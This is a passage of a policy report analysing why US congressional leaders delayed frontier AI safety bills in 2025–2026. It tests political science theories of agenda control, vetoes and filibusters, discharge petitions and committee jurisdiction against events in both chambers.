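The commerce secretary would be able to ask developers for proof that they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, an obligation lawyers call a duty of care. The secretary could also send government auditors to test the companies' products. Reuters could not establish what would count as "reasonable". Depending on how strict the definition is, a company might have to change how it builds models or do little more than paperwork.

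The senators were also considering a role for federal courts, where companies could challenge a government decision to block the release of a model it considered unsafe. The same part of the bill would stop states from enforcing their own laws on certain risks from AI models. In these respects the bill resembled the FRONTIER Act. The Senate's Republican leader was therefore helping to write a bill that could have been stricter than several proposals from ordinary members, depending on details the negotiators had not settled.

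Senate talks on a bipartisan AI safety bill went from promising to stalled in less than three weeks. On 10 September, *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported that senators from both parties might introduce the bill as early as the following week. A day later, *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* (Gold, 2026) described disputes over how far the legislation should go. The bill was still the one most likely to advance that year.

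Thune defended the idea of guardrails on 14 September, the day Trump wrote that AI needed none except a strong president. The next day he called his bill with Klobuchar the "right approach" but was unsure whether it would get "any traction". Republican senators had their weekly policy lunch that day, and several said they had not discussed AI regulation in any depth. The lunch was an obvious chance to count Republican votes for a bill, so Thune does not seem to have been pushing his colleagues very hard.

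By 29 September the talks had stalled. *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that Cruz and Klobuchar said there would be no committee action before the election. It was unclear whether the senators could even introduce a bill by then. Cruz said that he wanted to move forward but that the two parties had not agreed on the text, so any markup would have to wait for the lame-duck session. "I'm frustrated by that," he said. In November he hoped that Republicans and Democrats would find common ground on catastrophic risk in the next Congress.

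One likely obstacle was Cantwell, the senior Democrat on Cruz's committee. She had given the negotiators her views but was not part of the talks in mid-September. She opposed a light-touch approach and did not want a weak federal standard to displace state laws. On the Senate floor on 15 September she asked for strong federal standards, independent testing and "real safeguards". Thune and Cruz could have tried to bypass her, since Klobuchar was already negotiating with them. But Republicans held only 53 seats, so Thune needed at least seven Democrats to end debate, and many Democrats would probably have looked to Cantwell for guidance.

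In Thune's defense, there was no finished bill for him to schedule, and forcing a vote on an unfinished one could have made a bipartisan issue partisan. Trump had also suggested that he would not sign new rules. Even so, as both a party leader and one of the bill's authors, Thune had more influence than an ordinary sponsor over whether it got finished, and he made no public commitment to give it floor time.

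Barrasso was more pessimistic about a vote and pointed to other legislative priorities. He did not offer to help find votes, but he may have been predicting the outcome rather than objecting, since a whip's job is to know how members will vote.

### Trump's position

President Trump leads the party that controls Congress until January, and he can veto bills for two more years. On returning to office in 2025, he revoked President Joe Biden's executive order on AI oversight. That November, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told him in the Oval Office that a patchwork of state laws could make the United States lose the AI race. Trump said the administration should deal with those laws by executive order, according to Hindustan Times' *The Silicon Valley Campaign to Win Trump Over on AI Regulation*. Semafor's *Democrats fighting to preserve states’ ability to regulate AI* (2025) reported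 that he also asked Congress to ban state AI laws.

In a framework for AI legislation published in March 2026, the White House asked Congress to protect children, keep electricity costs from surging, respect intellectual property, prevent censorship and teach Americans to use AI. None of these requests, as AP described them, was for rules against severe harm from frontier models. An executive order that Trump signed in early June came closer by suggesting that companies give the government their latest models for a 30-day review before public release. Some in the administration objected even to this voluntary review, and Trump signed the order in private without advance notice.

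Trump's language in September was harsher than his record. He called fears about AI a hoax and wrote that there was a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centres that pleased only China. According to Financial Express' *'China has no guardrails'*, he said in a phone call that Huang put on speaker at a technology conference that robots and AI would not take over the world. He also claimed that the government already had "tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power" over AI companies and had stopped Anthropic from doing bad, or potentially bad, things.

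That claim is the best argument for his position. In June his administration restricted two Anthropic models under existing export controls, while Congress might need months or years to pass a new law. An informal arrangement with the president is also easier to adjust than a statute as the technology changes.

But those powers are of little use if officials don't know that something has gone wrong, and companies decide for themselves which incidents to disclose. The arrangement also depends on the judgement of whoever is president. Tillis, who was retiring from the Senate, rejected Trump's description of the issue as a hoax, although he also wanted industry to take the lead and Congress to write some of the industry's rules into law afterwards.

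Trump's tone changed after his party lost the election. "I don't mind guardrails," he told CBS in an interview reported on 9 November, and he was open to working with Democrats on them. He added that he did not want rules that would put the United States in "a deep second position" behind China, according to *Trump says AI risks can be managed, signals openness to guardrails* (2026). He also said that China had no guardrails, but China has had binding rules for public generative AI services since 2023.

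Trump named no rule that he would accept, so the remark is weak evidence that he would sign a particular bill. MeriTalk's *Democrats Eye Stronger AI Oversight in 120th Congress* reported that on election night he had posted a picture of a red hat with the word "Veto" on it, and that around the same time he had written that he was "100% in favor of Super Intelligence". He could hold these views and still sign a bill on audits or incident reports, but he would almost certainly veto the ban that Sanders and Casar want.

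### Jeffries and the Democrats' decision to wait

Jeffries made the strongest public call for action of any party leader that September. On 13 September he told ABC that Congress should take "decisive action now" to slow AI development and protect the public. He said AI would be a high priority when House Democrats met two days later, according to ABC News' *House Democratic Leader Jeffries calls on lawmakers to 'act urgently' on AI* (2026). He later called Trump's accord with the companies "entirely unenforceable".

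He was less clear about what Congress should pass. On 14 September he cited Trahan's work as an example of what his party was doing on AI. But when Trahan and Obernolte released their draft in June, the House Democratic commission rejected it the same day. The commission's leaders, Lieu, Foushee and Gottheimer, said it "does not meet the enormity of the moment". Lieu promised that the commission would give Jeffries its own framework by the end of the year, for use if Democrats won control.

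The commission had serious reasons for its decision. The draft would have blocked some state laws for three years, which the AFL-CIO, the American Civil Liberties Union and Americans for Responsible Innovation all opposed. Accepting it as a starting point could have made the preemption harder to remove later. By November Trahan was replacing the limit on state rules with a federal minimum that states could exceed, so holding out may have helped produce a text that more Democrats could support. But the decision also weakened the main bipartisan proposal when Scalise was already keeping his distance from it, and the commission had no finished alternative.

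In June, Semafor reported that a broad group of Democrats preferred to wait until after the election, when they might have more control over the final bill. When asked whether Congress could pass something in 2026, Cantwell replied, "It's June." *Democrats Warned Not to Upset Multi-Million Dollar AI Lobbyists* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that party strategists had also advised candidates in the spring not to antagonise well-funded pro-AI groups.

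It was reasonable for Democrats to wait, because they could expect a majority to give them the committee chairs, control of the House schedule, and a better bill than Johnson or Cruz would allow. They won that majority, but it was too small to pass a law without Republican help. The delay also left frontier developers without new federal rules for at least several more months, which is hard to reconcile with Jeffries's claim that Congress needed to act immediately.

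Jeffries could not schedule a vote himself while he was minority leader, and a discharge petition would not have helped much. Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July, and the House left for its long recess in mid-September, too soon for the bill to have spent the required 30 legislative days in committee. Jeffries's choices for January are therefore better evidence of his priorities than the lack of a vote in September.

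Those choices put AI behind other subjects. On 8 November, the Los Angeles Times' *House Democrats will start their majority focused on boosting healthcare* (2026) reported that the first votes would probably be on Medicaid and health insurance subsidies. Jeffries also promised to act quickly on the war with Iran and on tariffs, and he had five working groups preparing bills on the cost of living. By December, his plans for the first 100 days included food assistance, immigration and a ban on stock trading by members of Congress.

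Some of his rank-and-file members wanted action on AI safety sooner than he planned. The day after the election, Ansari wrote that the top item on the first day should be a pause on advanced AI development, regulation of the industry and a ban on superintelligence. Casar replied "Yes!" Both, however, want far stricter measures than most of their colleagues have supported.

Jeffries can defend putting health care first. New Medicaid work requirements take effect on 1 January 2027, and as many as 10.1 million people could lose coverage as a result, according to an analysis cited in *Elections Have Consequences* (2026). Democrats also expect to pass their health measures by simple majority through reconciliation, while safety rules for AI developers would probably need 60 votes in the Senate because they have little to do with the budget. But with about 260 Democrats in the House, Jeffries could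 still send an AI bill to the Senate early, while the health bill was being drafted.

*Democrats' AI Dilemma* (Mesa, 2026) relayed a Washington Sun report that an AI tool built by one of his staff had produced a memo in September recommending hearings "rather than a bill". His office said that he did not know about the tool and had never used its material. Because he may never have seen the memo, it is not evidence of what he wanted.

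### Lieu's move into the senior leadership

House Democrats chose Lieu as caucus chair by acclamation on 18 November, as Random Lengths News' *Rep. Ted Lieu Elected First Asian American House Democratic Caucus Chair* (2026) reported. If the House elects Jeffries as Speaker in January, Lieu, one of the most active writers of AI safety bills, will help lead the majority alongside Jeffries, majority leader Katherine Clark of Massachusetts and whip Pete Aguilar of California.

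Lieu will still have to persuade Jeffries and Clark to schedule AI bills, because the promotion does not give him control of the floor. Members may not have chosen him because of AI, since no one ran against him. Jacobs, who has also written safety proposals, ran for caucus vice chair and lost to Lauren Underwood of Illinois by 143 votes to 118, according to Metro Weekly's *Sarah McBride Becomes First Trans Member of House Leadership* (2026). There is no sign that the issue of AI decided that race either.

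Shortly after the election, Lieu said that the House would hold public hearings on AI and pass "reasonable guardrails on AI, and specifically data centers". He gave no date, but expected the legislation to come up after the first votes on health care and Iran. Such a bill might contain no AI safety measures, because data centre rules could deal with electricity bills and local objections without requiring developers to test their models.

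His own record makes that less likely, because he co-wrote the Kill Switch Act and is drafting a bill on testing and audits. His treatment of Trahan's draft is harder to interpret. He said in June that a sponsor has to build a consensus among members and outside groups first. That is sound advice for passing a law, but a leader might also say it to hold back a rival proposal. Trahan has since moved towards his position on state law, so he now has less reason to resist her bill.

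### Schumer's promises for January

Schumer met Altman in June. He made his most specific commitment on AI in November, through a spokeswoman, while he was asking Democratic senators to keep him as leader. Hickenlooper had written to Schumer and his challenger, Chris Van Hollen of Maryland, asking for a "day one plan for responsible regulation", and was withholding his endorsement. The spokeswoman said Schumer was working with the incoming committee chairs to "develop an ambitious AI agenda and hit the ground running in January". She promised comprehensive legislation on the serious risks AI poses to national security, workers and consumers.

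A leader has a strong incentive to make promises before a secret ballot, so the statement is modest evidence of what he will do. But it is a good example of how an ordinary member can put pressure on a leader without a petition or a floor vote. Schumer won 38 to 12 on 1 December, according to WPXI's *Schumer defeats Van Hollen to remain Senate Democratic leader*.

AI was less prominent in Schumer's case for himself. Before the ballot, he told reporters that Democrats had to lower costs and end corruption and chaos in the administration, according to Vanguard's *US Senate Democrats reelect Schumer as leader despite leftist challenge* (2026). NPR's *Senate Democrats pick Chuck Schumer to serve as majority leader* (2026) reported that he had pledged to focus on affordability and government accountability, the main subjects of the campaign. Electing Van Hollen might not have changed much at first,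 since he expected no big disagreement with Schumer over the first hundred days.

Schumer's best defence is that a comprehensive bill needs the committee chairs' support. Several are working on their own AI proposals, and they can stop a bill they had no part in writing. Consulting them before January could save months. It also lets him avoid saying which bill he supports, or whether he would accept a federal ceiling on state laws in return for Republican votes.

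Schumer will also need four Republican votes to reach the 60 needed for cloture. Hawley, Kennedy, Cruz and Thune have each written or worked on a safety proposal, but they want different bills, and a text that satisfied Cruz on state laws could lose Democrats such as Cantwell. After the election, Schumer would not say whether he would try to abolish the 60-vote requirement.

A veto might trouble Schumer less than it would a bill's sponsor. Speaking about his party's agenda in general, he said of Trump, "If he vetoes it, it will show the divisions." Adam Green of the Progressive Change Campaign Committee, which backs progressive candidates, was comfortable with Trump blocking a united Democratic Congress because he thought it would help the party in 2028. Democratic leaders could therefore hold the floor votes on AI safety bills that Johnson and Thune did not, while doing little to win the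 Republican support needed to enact them. On 4 December AP reported that there was still no clear consensus on which core ideas could make it into final legislation, and that lawmakers had not agreed whether that legislation should override state laws.

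## Political science research on why leaders block or delay bills

Leaders may keep a bill from a vote to protect their own party, or because they expect the Senate or the president to stop it. A party may prefer to wait for an election it expects to win, and sometimes a bill's supporters cannot agree on its contents. Political scientists have argued over these explanations for decades, using bills and votes mostly unrelated to AI. Which explanation applies to AI safety bills affects what to expect in 2027, because replacing Johnson as Speaker would help them a great deal if he was the main obstacle, but very little if the obstacle was the Senate, Trump or disagreement among the sponsors.

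### Protecting the party from a split

Cox and McCubbins, in *Setting the Agenda* (2005), describe the House majority as a cartel. Its members disagree about policy, but they run under the same party label and all suffer when voters turn against it. So they let a few colleagues control the schedule and expect them to keep bills that the party dislikes off the floor. Smith, Roberts and Vander Wielen (2012), summarising the argument in a chapter also called "Setting the Agenda", list these colleagues as the committee chairs, the Speaker and the Rules Committee. Cox and McCubbins think the majority has worked this way since 1890, when new House rules made it much harder for the minority to obstruct business.

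An example with invented numbers shows how a Speaker could block a bill that most of the House wants. Suppose the strictness of federal AI rules runs from 0 (no law) to 100 (a complete ban), and each member prefers the outcome closest to their own position. The middle member of the whole House is at 40, and the middle Republican is at 15. If a bill came to the floor with amendments allowed, a majority would amend it to 40. That is 25 points from the middle Republican, who is 15 points from no law. Most Republicans would therefore prefer no law, and a Speaker acting for them would not schedule the bill.

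But the middle Republican would prefer a law at 15 to no law. A Speaker who can bar amendments should therefore be willing to bring up a mild bill, so protecting the party doesn't by itself explain why no bill gets a vote.

The main test of the theory counts "rolls", which are bills that pass even though most members of the majority party vote against them. In a House with 220 majority members, a bill that 120 of them opposed would still pass if the other 100 and 118 minority members voted for it. The roll rate is the number of rolls divided by the number of final votes on bills. It should be close to zero if leaders control the agenda well, because they won't schedule votes that most of their party will lose.

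Some majorities manage this much better than others. Shor and Kistner, who study agenda control in state legislatures, give the New Hampshire House as an example. Its roll rate was 4.5% under Republicans and fell to 0.9% after Democrats won the chamber in 2012. When Republicans won it back in 2014, the rate jumped to 20%, meaning that in one of every five final votes, most Republicans were on the losing side.

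Cox and McCubbins also assume that agenda control helps the majority's members win elections, but the evidence for this is weak. *Agenda Control and Electoral Success in the U.S. House* tested the link with many statistical models. Blocking bills never had a robust effect on how the majority's candidates did in elections, and the majority's successes had a robust effect in only about 10% of the models. Leaders may still believe that blocking helps, which would be enough to make them do it.

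The roll rate is also limited because researchers can calculate it only from votes that took place. A rate of zero can result from a Speaker who blocks every bill that most of the party opposes, or from a party that agrees with the rest of the chamber. No AI safety bill has had a final vote, so researchers cannot use the roll rate to distinguish between these explanations for AI safety legislation.

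### Bipartisan bills and partisan votes

Laurel Harbridge's *Is Bipartisanship Dead?* (2015) uses cosponsorship as a record of what members want before leaders choose the bills, and compares it with recorded votes. The first analyses cover 1973 to 2004. Members can cosponsor a bill whether or not a leader likes it, but they can vote only on bills that reach the floor. Harbridge found that agreement across the parties continued in cosponsorship and in voice votes, where the House does not record individual positions, while recorded votes made it look as if the parties agreed on much less. If Republicans and Democrats had simply stopped agreeing, cosponsorship should have become more partisan too.

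In *Congress is more bipartisan than you think*, Harbridge attributes much of this gap to the leaders' choice of bills. She argues that leaders arrange the agenda to highlight conflict and play down agreement. That suits a party that wants voters to see how it differs from the other one, and members who fear a primary challenger more than the general election.

Part of the gap may arise because bipartisan bills are often minor, and a minor bill may pass by voice vote or lose its place to a more important one. Cosponsoring a bill also has much smaller consequences for a member than voting on it. Richman, reviewing the book, was persuaded by its case that bipartisanship survives, but thought the book gave plenty of reason to worry about the health of bipartisanship.

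Dobson and Lollis (2026) criticise an influential index from the Lugar Center because it counts cosponsors who signed at any stage, not only those who signed at the start. A late signer may be joining a bill that already looks likely to pass. The index also combines members who attract support from the other party with members who offer it, and it leaves out legislative leaders, so it can't be used to compare them with other members.

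### Counting to 60 and 67

Keith Krehbiel, who also co-wrote the study of cosponsorship timing, doubts that party leaders matter so much. In *Pivotal Politics* (1998), he argues that the decisive member is the one whose vote ends a filibuster or overrides a veto, not the one who completes a simple majority. He therefore expects gridlock even when one party holds Congress and the presidency, and expects the laws that do pass to have votes from both parties.

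If senators are ranked from most to least keen on AI rules, and the 60th is at 10 on the same invented scale, that senator would prefer anything below 20 to having no law. A bill at 40 would fail however much the Senate leader wanted it, while a bill at 15 could pass. A president at 5 would veto anything above 10, so supporters of the bill at 15 would need two-thirds of both chambers. A leader who foresees that the bill at 40 would fail doesn't need to block it and can simply choose not to spend a week on it.

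The theory also explains why a crisis can produce a law quickly. If an accident moved the 60th senator from 10 to 30, a bill at 40 would have the votes. Solender noted that recent bursts of bipartisan lawmaking came mostly during crises. After the pandemic and the attack on the Capitol of 6 January 2021, Congress passed bipartisan laws on infrastructure, semiconductors and gun safety. The Hugging Face breach may have moved some senators this way, but there is no sign that it led 60 of them to support the same bill.

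The 2026 election changed these numbers greatly. The table assumes that all 56 Democratic senators and all 260 House Democrats support a bill, that every member votes, and that Republicans win both remaining House runoffs.

| Vote in 2027 | Votes needed | Republicans needed | Share of that chamber's Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ending debate in the Senate | 60 | 4 | 9% |
| Overriding a veto in the Senate | 67 | 11 | 25% |
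| Passing a bill in the House | 218 | 0 | 0% |
| Overriding a veto in the House | 290 | 30 | 17% |

In the outgoing Senate, a bill that all 47 Democrats and independents supported would have needed 13 Republicans to end debate. From January it will need four, plus one for each Democrat who defects. If six Democrats defected over a ceiling on state AI laws, for instance, the sponsors would need ten Republicans to end debate and 17 to override a veto.

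Absences affect votes to end debate and votes to override a veto differently. Ending debate normally takes 60 votes, however many senators are present, so a supporter's absence has the same effect as a vote against. An override takes two-thirds of those voting, so absences can lower the number needed. If five House Republicans stayed away, the House would need 287 votes instead of 290, and 27 Republicans would be enough.

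This makes Trump a much bigger obstacle than the filibuster. Four Republican senators have worked on AI safety proposals, but overriding a veto would require 11 Republican senators and 30 Republican representatives to vote against their own party's president.

### Waiting for an election

Unlike the theories so far, which focus on the policies members want, Frances Lee's argument focuses on what they want for their party. For decades after 1932, Democrats seemed to have a permanent hold on Congress, so Republicans had to bargain if they wanted to influence a law. That changed in the 1980s. Control of some national institution could now change hands in almost every election, as Lee explained on The Page 99 Test (2016), a blog where writers discuss their own books.

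Lee's *Insecure Majorities* (2016) uses interviews and an analysis of Congress's record to show how this discourages cooperation. A minority that helps pass a popular law makes the majority look competent and gives voters less reason to replace it. The minority does better by finding issues on which the majority disagrees with the public. A minority that expects to win the next election can also hope to write the bill itself a few months later.

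The second motive is weaker than it looks in the case of AI, because winning Congress did not give Democrats the presidency. Suppose Democrats valued a compromise in 2026 at 5 points and their own bill at 10, and thought they had a 70% chance of winning both chambers. If winning guaranteed their bill, waiting would be worth 7 points, more than the compromise. But if they thought they would have only an even chance of getting the bill past the Senate and Trump after winning, waiting would be worth 3.5. On these invented figures, a Democrat who cared only about policy should have taken the compromise, unless it contained something unacceptable, such as a ban on stricter state laws. A Democrat who also wanted to campaign against Republican inaction had a stronger reason to wait.

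House Democrats' request that Johnson delay the September recess fits this account fairly well, although many of the signers may have been sincere. In *Action, not vacation*, Stan (2026) reports that 107 House Democrats signed, half of the total.

### A majority that cannot agree

Leaders often fail to pass the bills they want most. In *The Limits of Party* (2020), James Curry and Frances Lee followed 254 policy priorities of congressional majorities over about 30 years. The University of Maryland reported that only ten, or 4%, ended in a clear win without support from members of the minority party or its top leaders.

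Curry and Lee (2022), in *One Obstacle among Many*, extended the list to 284 priorities from 1985 to 2020. They drew the priorities from leaders' speeches at the start of each Congress and from bills given the low numbers that each chamber reserves for its majority leadership. They used press coverage to judge how much of each priority became law.

| Result for the majority party | One party held Congress and the presidency (69 priorities) | Divided control (215 priorities) |
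|---|---|---|
| Got most of what it wanted | 35% | 15% |
| Got some of what it wanted | 22% | 34% |
| Got no new law | 43% | 51% |

The failure rates in the bottom row are not statistically different, as Krehbiel would expect. The top row fits his view less well, since united control more than doubled a party's chance of a clear win.

Curry and Lee also identified the stage at which each failed priority stalled. About 30 priorities failed under unified control, about ten of them because of the 60-vote threshold. About seven passed one chamber but not the other, for reasons other than a filibuster. Another seven or so never reached a committee vote, about four cleared committee but not the floor, and about two failed because the chambers never settled their differences. Curry and Lee attribute all the failures not caused by the threshold, two-thirds of the total, to disagreement within the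 majority party.

The researchers made a fair effort not to understate the problem, counting a failure as a filibuster case even when the majority had merely decided not to try. But the press would not have reported some of those decisions. The research assistants who coded the failures also disagreed at first on about a quarter of the bills.

One of their examples closely resembles the position Democrats will hold in 2027. In 2009 and 2010, the party had 256 House seats, 59 or 60 senators and a president who wanted a climate change law. House Democrats still needed Republican votes to pass their bill. In the Senate, members from coal and oil states objected, the Senate version also lost the support of some conservation-minded Democrats, and the leaders never held a vote to end debate. The Democrats' new majorities are about as large in the House and slightly smaller in the Senate, and the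 president is now a Republican.

Curry and Lee also argue that parties prefer to keep their internal disagreements private, so a bill that divides a party usually dies in committee with little public notice. Parties complain loudly when the other side blocks something. A leader who blames the Senate, the calendar or the other party may therefore be covering for colleagues who could not agree.

These figures apply only in part to AI safety. They cover just the bills that leaders put at the top of their agenda, and AI safety was not obviously among those for either party in 2025. A bill that leaders care less about should do worse.

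### The Kids Online Safety Act

The Kids Online Safety Act shows what can happen to a bill with overwhelming support, although it is not an AI safety measure. Senators Blumenthal and Blackburn wrote the bill, which would require online platforms to take reasonable care to protect minors from harms such as bullying and the promotion of eating disorders. By early 2024 it had more than 60 Senate cosponsors, and on 30 July the Senate passed it 91 to 3 as part of a package with a children's privacy bill.

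The House Energy and Commerce Committee approved an amended version in September 2024. Johnson never brought the bill to the floor, and it lapsed when the Congress ended in January. He said he supported its purpose but worried about its effect on free speech. Some House Republicans feared that federal officials would use it to suppress conservative views.

Krehbiel's explanation does not fit this case well. The bill had 31 more votes than it needed to end debate in the Senate and 24 more than it needed there to override a veto, and President Biden wanted to sign it. The obstacle was in the House, and most likely in its majority party. Cox and McCubbins can explain Johnson's decision if those Republican objections were widespread, but Harbridge's picture of leaders passing over a bipartisan bill fits better if they came from a few members. Because the House did not vote, nobody can be sure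 how widespread the objections were.

Lee's argument is also less convincing here, because senators of both parties voted for the bill three months before an election. But some may have found it easy to vote yes because they expected the House to change or stop the bill.

Johnson's remarks on AI two years later followed a similar line. He accepted that the risks were serious, but said in September 2026 that Congress couldn't rush AI legislation, as WLRN reported, and that it should "not smother American innovation". A Speaker who held back the children's bill after 91 senators voted for it could also hold back the FRONTIER Act. The AI safety bills are also in a weaker position, because none has shown nearly as much support. The Hawley-Blumenthal testing bill, for example, had two cosponsors nine months after its introduction.

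### Discharge petitions in practice

House members have used discharge petitions to bypass Johnson more often than any earlier Speaker. Axios' *Mike Johnson gets bypassed more than any past speaker* (2026) counted eight petitions that had reached 218 signatures in this Congress by 20 May 2026. Only 37 had done so in the previous 90 years, fewer than one per Congress, according to Axios' *Hill Leaders* (2026). The petition on a second Epstein files bill reached 218 on 11 November 2026, making it at least the ninth. ABC News reported a total of eight that day, but probably left this petition out.

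These are six of the successful petitions.

| Subject | Date filed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Proxy voting for new parents in the House | 10 March 2025 | A deal with Johnson avoided a vote |
| Bargaining rights of federal workers | 4 June 2025 | Bill passed the House |
| Epstein files | 2 September 2025 | Bill became law on 19 November 2025 |
| Health insurance subsidies | 12 November 2025 | Bill passed the House |
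| Faster talks on first union contracts | 20 April 2026 | Bill passed the House |
| Second Epstein files bill | 31 August 2026 | House could vote from early December |

Some discharge petitions are the best direct evidence for agenda control, because they reveal bills that most of the House would pass but the Speaker would not schedule. The clearest example is the first Epstein bill, which Johnson kept off the floor for months. Once the petition succeeded and Trump dropped his opposition, the House passed the bill 427 to 1. That vote does not count as a roll, since nearly every Republican voted yes, so a researcher who looked only at roll rates would miss the leaders' resistance to the bill.

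The union bill is more typical of the cases Cox and McCubbins describe. Seven Republicans and 211 Democrats signed the petition, and 28 Republicans voted for the bill, according to the Washington Examiner's *How the 'discharge petition' is frustrating House leadership*. Those 28 were about one in eight House Republicans, so Johnson was holding back a bill most of his party opposed.

Measures that got past the Speaker seldom became law. By mid-June members had filed 23 petitions in this Congress, and six had led to a bill or resolution passing the House, the Examiner reported. Only the Epstein bill had become law, and several of the others were stuck in the Senate. The research on House leaders helps explain why these measures needed a petition, and Krehbiel's Senate and veto thresholds probably explain why most of them stalled after passing the House.

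Republican leaders have fought back against discharge petitions. When the petition on proxy voting succeeded, Johnson and the Republicans on the Rules Committee put language into a special rule to kill it, but nine Republicans helped defeat the rule. Roll Call's *Epstein discharge petition picks up decisive signature in the House* (2025) reports that Johnson then cancelled votes for the rest of the week and made a deal with the petition's sponsor, Anna Paulina Luna of Florida. He later suggested changing the rules to make petitions harder, and Scalise said he wanted a higher threshold. According to Exiled Policy's *The Discharge Petition Process Is a Way to Break the Legislative Logjam*, Virginia Foxx, the North Carolina Republican who chairs the Rules Committee, wanted back the money she had given to colleagues in competitive seats, several of whom had signed petitions. Those colleagues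 include Fitzpatrick, who signed Beyer's letter on AI, and Lawler, who co-wrote the Stop Rogue AI Act.

There is no sign that anyone filed a discharge petition for an AI safety bill in 2025 or 2026. The titles of the Clerk of the House's first ten petitions do not mention AI, nor do those of three later ones from the summer of 2026. Titles are not conclusive, because members often attach a petition to an old bill with a vague name and then replace its text. The first Epstein petition, for example, officially concerned a bill "to advance responsible policies". The Clerk of the House's *Discharge Petition No. 27* (2026), apparently the second Epstein petition, used the same bill. But the sponsors of an AI petition would have wanted publicity to collect signatures, and press accounts of the AI bills do not mention one.

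The 30-legislative-day wait is part of the reason, since the FRONTIER Act and the AI Kill Switch Act were too new to qualify before the recess. Casar introduced the superintelligence ban, H.R. 10538, on 24 September, after the House had left, as The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* reported. But the wait does not fully explain it, because the AI Whistleblower Protection Act had been in committee since May 2025, and a sponsor in a hurry could have used an old bill with a vague title, as Massie did.

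The petition also had some chance of reaching 218 signatures. If all 214 House Democrats had signed, it would have needed four Republicans, and 12 Republicans had already sponsored an AI safety proposal, signed Beyer's letter or helped to found the safety caucus. Donald Norcross, a New Jersey Democrat, got the union petition to 218 signatures within a month of its filing.

But choosing a text for the petition would have been hard. Democrats who signed a petition on the FRONTIER Act as written would have been helping to force a vote on preempting California's safety law, and almost no Republicans would have signed one on the ban. Obernolte also had a reason to avoid a fight with his own leaders. In September he told Saxena that the parts of his package could become a single bill, ready for a floor vote in December. A petition would have destroyed whatever goodwill he had with Guthrie and Scalise.

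The lack of a petition makes it harder to argue that Johnson was blocking a majority. Even if all 107 Democrats who wrote to him in September wanted a binding safety law, they and the 62 representatives who had taken some other public step would total 169, counting twice anyone in both groups. That is 49 short of 218, and those members had not agreed on a bill.

### How the explanations fit the AI bills

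Several facts about AI legislation fit almost every explanation. Johnson scheduled no AI safety bill. He may have been protecting his party, he may have preferred partisan votes, he may have expected a veto, or no text may have had enough support. It is nearly as hard to tell why the Senate talks stalled, because Thune needed at least seven Democrats, Trump had suggested he would not sign new rules, the negotiators disagreed about the text and an election was weeks away.

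Republican leaders wanted a ban on state AI laws in 2025 but could not unite their own party behind it. Curry and Lee's work best explains that failure, although Cox and McCubbins would also expect leaders to drop a proposal once it divides their members. The eleven bills that the House Science Committee approved in July 2026 are closer to Harbridge's pattern, because they came from a bipartisan package and dealt partly with uncontroversial matters such as research funding and teacher training. However, the House had very little time in session between the committee votes and the recess.

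Kennedy's kill switch bill doesn't fit any of the theories neatly. The one senator who objected to passing it without a vote was not a party leader, nor was he close to being the 60th most willing member of the Senate. Thune could have tried to bring the bill up through the slower regular process, but nobody knows whether it had the 60 votes it needed.

The explanations will be easier to tell apart in the new Congress than in the old one, because the leaders and the margins change while the president stays the same.

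| Explanation | AI evidence that fits it badly | What to expect in 2027 if it is right |
|---|---|---|
| Leaders protect their party (Cox and McCubbins) | Thune helped to write a safety bill himself | Jeffries schedules AI bills that most Democrats like and holds back any that split them over state law |
| Leaders prefer partisan bills (Harbridge) | The bipartisan bills had few cosponsors | Democratic AI bills get votes ahead of bipartisan ones |
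| The filibuster and veto decide (Krehbiel) | Bills on uncontroversial subjects had no House vote either | The only AI law is one that at least four Republican senators and Trump accept |
| Parties hold out for electoral advantage (Lee) | Trahan, Lieu and others worked with Republicans through the campaign | Democrats pass a strict bill, Trump vetoes it and they campaign on the veto in 2028 |
| The majority cannot agree (Curry and Lee) | Kennedy's bill failed on one objection from outside the talks | No major AI safety bill reaches the House floor until Trahan and Lieu settle on a text |

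More than one of these could happen. For example, Democrats might spend months agreeing on a bill that the president then vetoes. In Curry and Lee's data, majority parties under divided government got at least part of what they wanted on 49% of their priorities, and most of those laws were compromises. That would be encouraging for AI safety if the leaders treated it as a priority. Jeffries and Schumer's opening speeches in January, and the bills they choose for their reserved numbers, will be an early indication of whether they do.

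## Committee jurisdiction and the proposed select committee on AI

By December 2026, four of the main AI safety bills sat in five committees, four in the House and one in the Senate. Each committee has its own chair, staff and calendar, and none is responsible for AI as a whole. Some members therefore want Congress to set up a new committee on AI. Some incoming chairs of the existing committees are working against the idea, so the dispute may show resistance that does not start with party leaders.

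### Why AI bills scatter

The Speaker refers a bill according to what its text would do, and the agency it would put in charge often determines which committee gets it. The AI Kill Switch Act would let the Department of Homeland Security shut systems down, so it went to the Homeland Security Committee. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act is about what employers may do to their staff, so it went to Education and Workforce. The FRONTIER Act would rely on the Commerce Department and went mainly to Energy and Commerce. If Lieu and Moran had given the shutdown power in the AI Kill Switch Act to the Commerce Department, their bill would probably have gone to Guthrie's Energy and Commerce Committee too. Sponsors can therefore influence which chair they have to deal with.

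The agency doesn't always settle it. Hawley and Blumenthal's bill would have the Energy Department test AI systems, yet it went to Senate Commerce.

David King's *Turf Wars* (1997), a study of how congressional committees acquire jurisdiction, helps explain why chairs care so much about referrals. A committee's jurisdiction comes partly from the written rules and partly from precedent, which King likens to common law. When a new subject falls between the written categories, ambitious members hold hearings on it and draft bills so that they will be referred to their own committee. Each referral strengthens that committee's claim to the next bill on the subject. When Congress eventually rewrites the rules, it mostly records the jurisdiction that committees have already gained through referrals.

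Frontier AI is at an early stage of that process, and members are already claiming jurisdiction over it. In November the Republican chair of the House Intelligence Committee kept the committee out of interviews with Nvidia's chief executive about chip exports. Jim Himes of Connecticut, its senior Democrat, replied that the committee's regular briefings made it "uniquely positioned" to ask the questions and that it would pursue them in 2027, according to Hendrix and Jackson.

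The table shows which committees received the four bills and who was the senior Democrat on each committee in 2026. These Democrats are the most likely to become chairs in January, although their party has not yet confirmed them.

| Bill | Committee | Senior Democrat |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | House Energy and Commerce | Frank Pallone |
| FRONTIER Act | House Science | Zoe Lofgren |
| AI Kill Switch Act | House Homeland Security | Bennie Thompson |
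| AI Whistleblower Protection Act | House Education and Workforce | Bobby Scott |
| Hawley-Blumenthal testing bill | Senate Commerce | Maria Cantwell |

### How many chairs can delay a bill

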